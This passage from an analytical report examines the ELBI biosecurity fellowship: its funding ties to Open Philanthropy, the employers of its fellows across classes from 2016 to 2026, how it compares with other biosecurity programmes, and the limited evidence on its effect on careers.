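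Yassif later joined ELBI's Executive Steering Committee, which advises the fellowship. The 2018 yearbook lists her as one of the committee's 16 members and as a former Open Philanthropy programme officer. Most of the others came from government, defence and the life sciences, including serving officials from the White House, the CDC and the British defence staff. The head of a Defense Department programme on biological threats was also a member, two years after the department stopped paying for ELBI.

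The earlier funder, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had been much better represented. In 2015 the UPMC Center for Health Security listed four people from the agency on a committee of 20, three of them ex officio. Yassif's seat gave Open Philanthropy less influence than that, since she no longer worked there. The Center's own staff reviewed the applications, so committee members did not clearly have any say over who became a fellow.

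By then Yassif had been at several organisations with the same funder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative announced her arrival together with a new Open Philanthropy grant, its third in about a year. She later became a vice president there. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) discusses biological events that could endanger civilisation's long-term survival. People who move between a fellowship, its funder and the funder's other grantees can spread useful knowledge, but this movement also makes it harder to find someone to judge any one of these organisations who has no connection with the others.

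### Where the fellows work

The fellows' employers roughly indicate how many come from effective altruism. The table counts fellows whose listed employer belongs to effective altruism or works mainly on existential or global catastrophic risks. The government column counts people who work in national, regional or local government, legislatures or armed forces in any country. It leaves out contractors, universities, hospitals and international bodies such as the World Health Organization and the European Commission.

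| Class | Fellows | Effective altruist or catastrophic-risk employer | Borderline cases | Government or military employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 15 (54%) |
| 2017 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 11 (39%) |
| 2018 | 28 | 1 (4%) | 0 | 7 (25%) |
| 2019 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 0 | 11 (37%) |
| 2021 | 30 | 1 (3%) | 0 | 9 (30%) |
| 2022 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 1 | 9 (30%) |
| 2023 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 7 (23%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 1 | 6 (20%) |
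| 2025 | 31 | 3 (10%) | 0 | 9 (29%) |
| 2026 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 0 | 7 (28%) |

The Center's alumni list includes a class of 2021, though its yearly notices had left it unclear whether there was one. Counting that class raises ELBI's total from twelve classes and 342 fellows to thirteen classes and 372 fellows. It also explains why the Center called 2023 the tenth year. The Center's May 2022 notice, which called 2022 the eighth year, apparently left out the 2021 class.

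The five fellows counted in the class of 2026, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced it, show how varied these employers are:

- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks
- SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works against catastrophic pandemics
- the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which deals with the danger of bacteria built from mirror-image molecules
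- GovAI, which studies how to govern artificial intelligence
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

Only some of these organisations would call themselves effective altruist. The clearest examples are from earlier years, when ELBI had one fellow from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) and one each from 80,000 Hours and Effective Giving (2024).

The borderline cases are Alvea, a vaccine company whose founders came from effective altruism; Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group; and The Future Society, which works on AI policy. The table also leaves out the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank with a wider remit, which had a fellow in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Counting the six fellows from these four organizations would raise the total for 2022 to 2026 from 13 of 147 fellows (9%) to 19 (13%). Government employees made up 26% of those classes.

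The share of class members from effective altruist and catastrophic-risk organisations has risen from 3% in the classes of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 combined. But the numbers are small, so two or three admissions can change a class's percentage a lot. The 2023 class had no one who clearly came from such an organisation.

The fall in government fellows came earlier and was larger. In the last class under the Defense Department, more than half the fellows worked for government, including three at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was paying for the programme. The UPMC Center for Health Security also listed five contractors serving defence or homeland security agencies. By 2018 the government share had halved. Most of those places went to people from universities, companies and health organisations, not to effective altruists, who had only one fellow in the 2017 and 2018 classes combined.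 No fellow since 2016 has listed Open Philanthropy as an employer.

The count is based on people's employers, which don't establish what they believe, so it could be too high or too low. A biologist at SecureBio may have no interest in effective altruism, and a civil servant may give a tenth of their salary to effective altruist charities. University affiliations can also hide relevant work. The alumni list gives Snyder-Beattie's employer as the University of Oxford, and he appears in the table only because the yearbook named his institute. The Center published less detail about later classes, so the table may miss later participants in similar positions.

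The numbers may have risen partly because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security widened eligibility in 2022. Seven of the 13 clear cases since then worked for organisations based in Britain. Britain had few places before, and the study of existential risk is unusually well established there. Several of the other employers did not exist in 2016. The Center has not published where unsuccessful applicants worked, so the rise could reflect its preferences, a change in who applies, or both.

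The connection with catastrophic-risk research also predates Open Philanthropy's grants. Seth Baum, a fellow in 2015, was executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank he had co-founded in 2011 to study nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to civilisation. The Center admitted him while the Defense Department was still paying for the fellowship.

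## Where does ELBI stand among biosecurity training programmes, and does it work?

ELBI mostly serves people who already work in biosecurity or a related profession. Other programmes teach beginners, pay for research or place people in government jobs. ELBI has a strong reputation and some successful alumni, but how much the fellowship contributed to their success is unknown.

### How effective altruists advertise ELBI

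The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a website for jobs, fellowships and courses, listed ELBI twice before the September 2026 deadline. One entry gave the location as "Global" and the other as Baltimore, although fellows do not have to relocate. Both recommended the fellowship for building skills, learning about important causes and testing whether a career suits the applicant. Neither mentioned the entry requirements. The board acknowledges that an AI system wrote the descriptions, so their wording is poor evidence of what effective altruists think of ELBI.

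The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists ELBI first among four routes into biosecurity policy in its career review *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, but does not say whether the order is a ranking. The charity also asks readers of the review whether they are deeply concerned about catastrophic risks, especially extinction. ELBI does not require applicants to have this concern.

A better reason to apply is the review's general advice to develop "T-shaped" expertise, meaning deep knowledge of one area and broad familiarity with the rest of the field. ELBI can help with the breadth, for example by introducing a virologist to arms-control lawyers and hospital planners.

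The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* lists ELBI beside newer fellowships, including Pivotal's on biodefence and CBAI's on AI and biosecurity. Its author, who supports student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote it in a personal capacity. The post cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, and it identifies a shortage of people as the main constraint. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about biosecurity in 2016. ELBI has admitted 372 people, so even if all 160 were former fellows, most of its fellows would not be working full-time on these threats.

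### How ELBI compares with five other programmes

The easiest programme to enter is BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity*, a free online course that assumes no knowledge of biology. Participants read and write for two to three hours before each session, then discuss the material by video in groups of about eight. Graduates can apply for grants to start projects or change careers. According to the forum post, Coefficient Giving has begun to collaborate with BlueDot on such grants.

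ERA, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge, England, designed a full-time programme on AI and biosecurity with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA scheduled the first round for January to March 2026. Each fellow has an expert mentor and works on a research project, for example on how to test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. ERA accepts applications from any adult, including people with a background in policy or machine learning.

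The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people to work in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Fellows in the 2027 class train remotely for three months while keeping their jobs, then look for a host with Horizon's help, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The programme covers biotechnology, AI and other new technologies.

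The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, runs the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, which the Hertz Foundation describes as fully funded, non-resident and for people early or midway through their careers. The council also offers a biodefence bootcamp for people with at least ten years' experience. According to *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, participants take an online course equivalent to a condensed college semester, then meet for two and a half days in the United States.

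The Brown University Pandemic Center runs a fellowship for professionals in Africa. Its *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement* describes a three-year project with $900,000 from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation outside effective altruism. Each fellow works with a partner organisation on a particular policy issue, such as compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

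| Programme | Career stage | Length | Pay | Main activity | Known funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBI | graduate degree, doctoral place or 3 years' experience | 10 months, part-time | none, but travel, meals and lodging covered | workshops and networking | Coefficient Giving |
| BlueDot course | any | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | none, but free | introductory reading and discussion | not stated |
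| ERA fellowship | any adult | 8 weeks, full-time | £5,250, plus accommodation and travel | supervised research | not stated |
| Horizon fellowship | from students to people with 12 or more years' experience | 6 or 12 months, full-time, with renewal possible for the longer term | base salary from $78,000 to over $190,000 | work in government or a think tank | Good Ventures and others |
| Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs | early to mid-career | up to 1 year, non-resident | fully funded | work against bioweapons programmes | Open Philanthropy |
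| Brown fellowship | at least 5 years of postgraduate experience | 1 year, up to half-time | $30,000 | policy work with a partner organisation | Carnegie Corporation |

ELBI stands out by offering a lasting network to people who already work in the field. The class of 2026 included staff of the CDC, the World Health Organization, the European Commission and the British Home Office. An official in one of these organisations probably couldn't leave for eight weeks of research and has little need of a government placement, but may be able to spare about nine days a year for ELBI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counted more than 330 ELBI alumni in December 2025, and a new fellow could meet them at the annual symposium. The council's bootcamp has a similar format and also promises a professional network, but most ELBI applicants would be too junior for it.

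ELBI is less useful to someone who needs an income while changing careers. The Brown fellowship gives fellows much more time to work on a problem and may not cost much more per person. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) announced seven fellows for the first year. If the grant were split evenly over three years, it would provide about $43,000 per fellow, though that also covers an online training course for a larger group. ELBI's 2016 grant provided at most $32,700 per fellow, not adjusted for the decade of inflation since.

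People can also take more than one of these programmes. Genevieve Rogers was a Horizon fellow at the Defense Department when she joined ELBI's class of 2025. Adam Abdullahi, from the same class, is one of Brown's seven fellows and works with IBBIS, which promotes safeguards on DNA synthesis.

Several of the programmes share a funder too. Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks* lists six grants to the council worth about $12.4 million, some for work other than fellowships. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in funding for Horizon from tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, the most of any of the 11 funders. If Good Ventures lost interest in biosecurity, ELBI and two of its closest alternatives could all lose funding at once.

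### The evidence that ELBI works

There appears to be no public evaluation of ELBI, survey of its alumni or data on their later careers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists past classes on its website, but gives only each fellow's employer at the time they joined. Finding out how many fellows from 2014 still work in biosecurity would require looking them up one by one.

There is better evidence of the fellowship's reputation. When two doctoral students from George Mason University won places in the class of 2025, a fellow student wrote in the Pandora Report, the newsletter of the university's biodefence programme, that ELBI was "the most distinguished and prestigious fellowship" in the profession. The university's announcement, *Schar School Biodefense Students Selected for Distinguished Fellowship* (2025), changed this to "one of the most". The praise came from a programme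 that was celebrating its own students and had already sent at least six people to ELBI. But these people also know the field, and one of the new fellows said others had spoken highly of ELBI to her since she was an undergraduate.

Far more professionals also apply to ELBI than it can admit, so many of them evidently think the fellowship is worth having. But they may want the prestige as much as the workshops, and prestige can help one candidate get a job over another without strengthening the field.

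Some alumni later took influential posts. Michelle Rozo was a congressional fellow when she joined the class of 2018, and later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The classes of 2024, 2025 and 2026 each included someone from that commission. Rozo may have recommended ELBI to colleagues, or the commission may employ the kind of people who apply to ELBI anyway.

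Andrew Snyder-Beattie, also from the class of 2018, investigated Open Philanthropy's $2,050,000 grant to the Council on Strategic Risks in November 2020, which was partly meant to expand the Council's fellowship. ELBI's network therefore includes people who influence policy and funding. But these cases are hand-picked, and nobody publishes a list of fellows who left the field.

Horizon provides slightly more information, reporting that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after their fellowships. For an earlier review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and people who knew the programme. Every fellow it interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

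The same statistic would be weaker evidence of ELBI's success. Horizon tries to move people into policy, so their later jobs are at least relevant to whether it works. Many ELBI fellows already work for a health ministry, a defence laboratory or a university when they join. If 90% of them were still in biosecurity five years later, that could be just because people tend to stay in their professions.

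### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

ELBI accepts about one applicant in ten, partly on the basis of their accomplishments and letters of recommendation. Employers look for the same things when they fill senior posts. If the Center chooses well, its fellows will do better than the applicants it rejects, even if the workshops have no effect.

Suppose that ten years later 40% of fellows hold senior posts in biosecurity, compared with 15% of rejected applicants overall and 35% of those who only just missed a place. Most of the 25-point gap between fellows and rejected applicants would then come from selection. ELBI's own effect would be nearer five percentage points, or one or two people in a class of 30. At the 2016 grant's rate of $915,000 a year, each additional senior person would have cost about $600,000. That could still be good value, since one capable official can matter a great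 deal in an epidemic.

The Center could test this by asking the last ten people it admitted to each class, and the ten it came closest to admitting, about their work five and ten years later, then comparing the two groups. It should have plenty of unsuccessful applicants to choose from, because the six classes since 2018 with published applicant totals had roughly 1,300 unsuccessful applications.

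Some applicants who narrowly missed a place will have joined Horizon or another programme instead. The test is still useful, because a funder needs to know what ELBI adds to the opportunities people would otherwise find. The Center's efforts to balance each class are a bigger problem. An applicant might have lost a place to a slightly weaker candidate from a country with no other fellow, so the two groups would differ in more than luck. The Center could avoid this by admitting its clear favourites and drawing lots for the last few places among applicants it considered equally good.

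Even ten years of classes would give only about 100 people in each group, so a gap of up to 13 percentage points in the share with senior posts could easily arise by chance. The comparison could detect a large effect on careers, but would probably miss an effect of five percentage points.

Measuring contacts might work better, since they are what ELBI most directly provides. The Center could ask applicants whom they would call about an unfamiliar problem, such as a suspicious DNA order or a shortage of hospital beds, and repeat the question two years later. If fellows gained many more useful contacts outside their own specialism than narrowly rejected applicants did, the fellowship would be succeeding at least in providing contacts. Measuring whether those contacts improve decisions in an outbreak is much harder.

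If Open Philanthropy had made such a follow-up a condition of its 2016 grant, the earliest results would have been available years ago.

### Does career advice mislead young people?

In a recent dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a young writer who had discovered biosecurity in 2023 complained that advisers encourage students to enter the field without telling them how hard it is to find a job. The writer argued that courses and short research projects are easy enough to find, but that full-time posts usually go to people with advanced degrees or years of experience, even though students hear that another degree would be a waste of time. The writer cited the entry requirements of ELBI, Horizon and the Council on Strategic Risks as examples of the high bar.

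Someone who works on the 80,000 Hours job board replied with figures for the biosecurity jobs it had advertised in 2025. Of 287 jobs, 144 were open to people with less than five years' experience, but only 44 were labelled as entry-level. Another commenter pointed out that strong competition could mean that the people hired had much more experience than the stated minimum. The original writer added that many supposedly junior openings were part-time projects, asked for a postgraduate degree or were also open to senior candidates.

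Another commenter conceded that past field-building in biosecurity had been poor, but said that it had begun to improve in recent months, citing ERA's fellowship as the main example. They saw little dishonesty, because few organisations were pushing people into the field. They also thought it sensible to spend most effort on people with doctorates or other experience, who were still a largely untapped source of talent.

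The young writer seems right that a first job is hard to find. An eight-week fellowship can help someone discover whether they like the work, but it does not create a job for them. If new courses attract people faster than employers can hire them, adding more entry-level courses could make first jobs even harder to find.

The complaint is weaker against ELBI, which states its requirements plainly and does not promise anyone a job. Because the fellowship is meant to connect professionals, it has good reason to admit people who already have careers. However, ELBI has tightened its entry rules since the class of 2018, making it harder for beginners to get in.

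The advertising is easier to criticise. The opportunities board presented ELBI as a way to test a career, and a student who read only the board's short descriptions could have started the essay before learning that they were ineligible.
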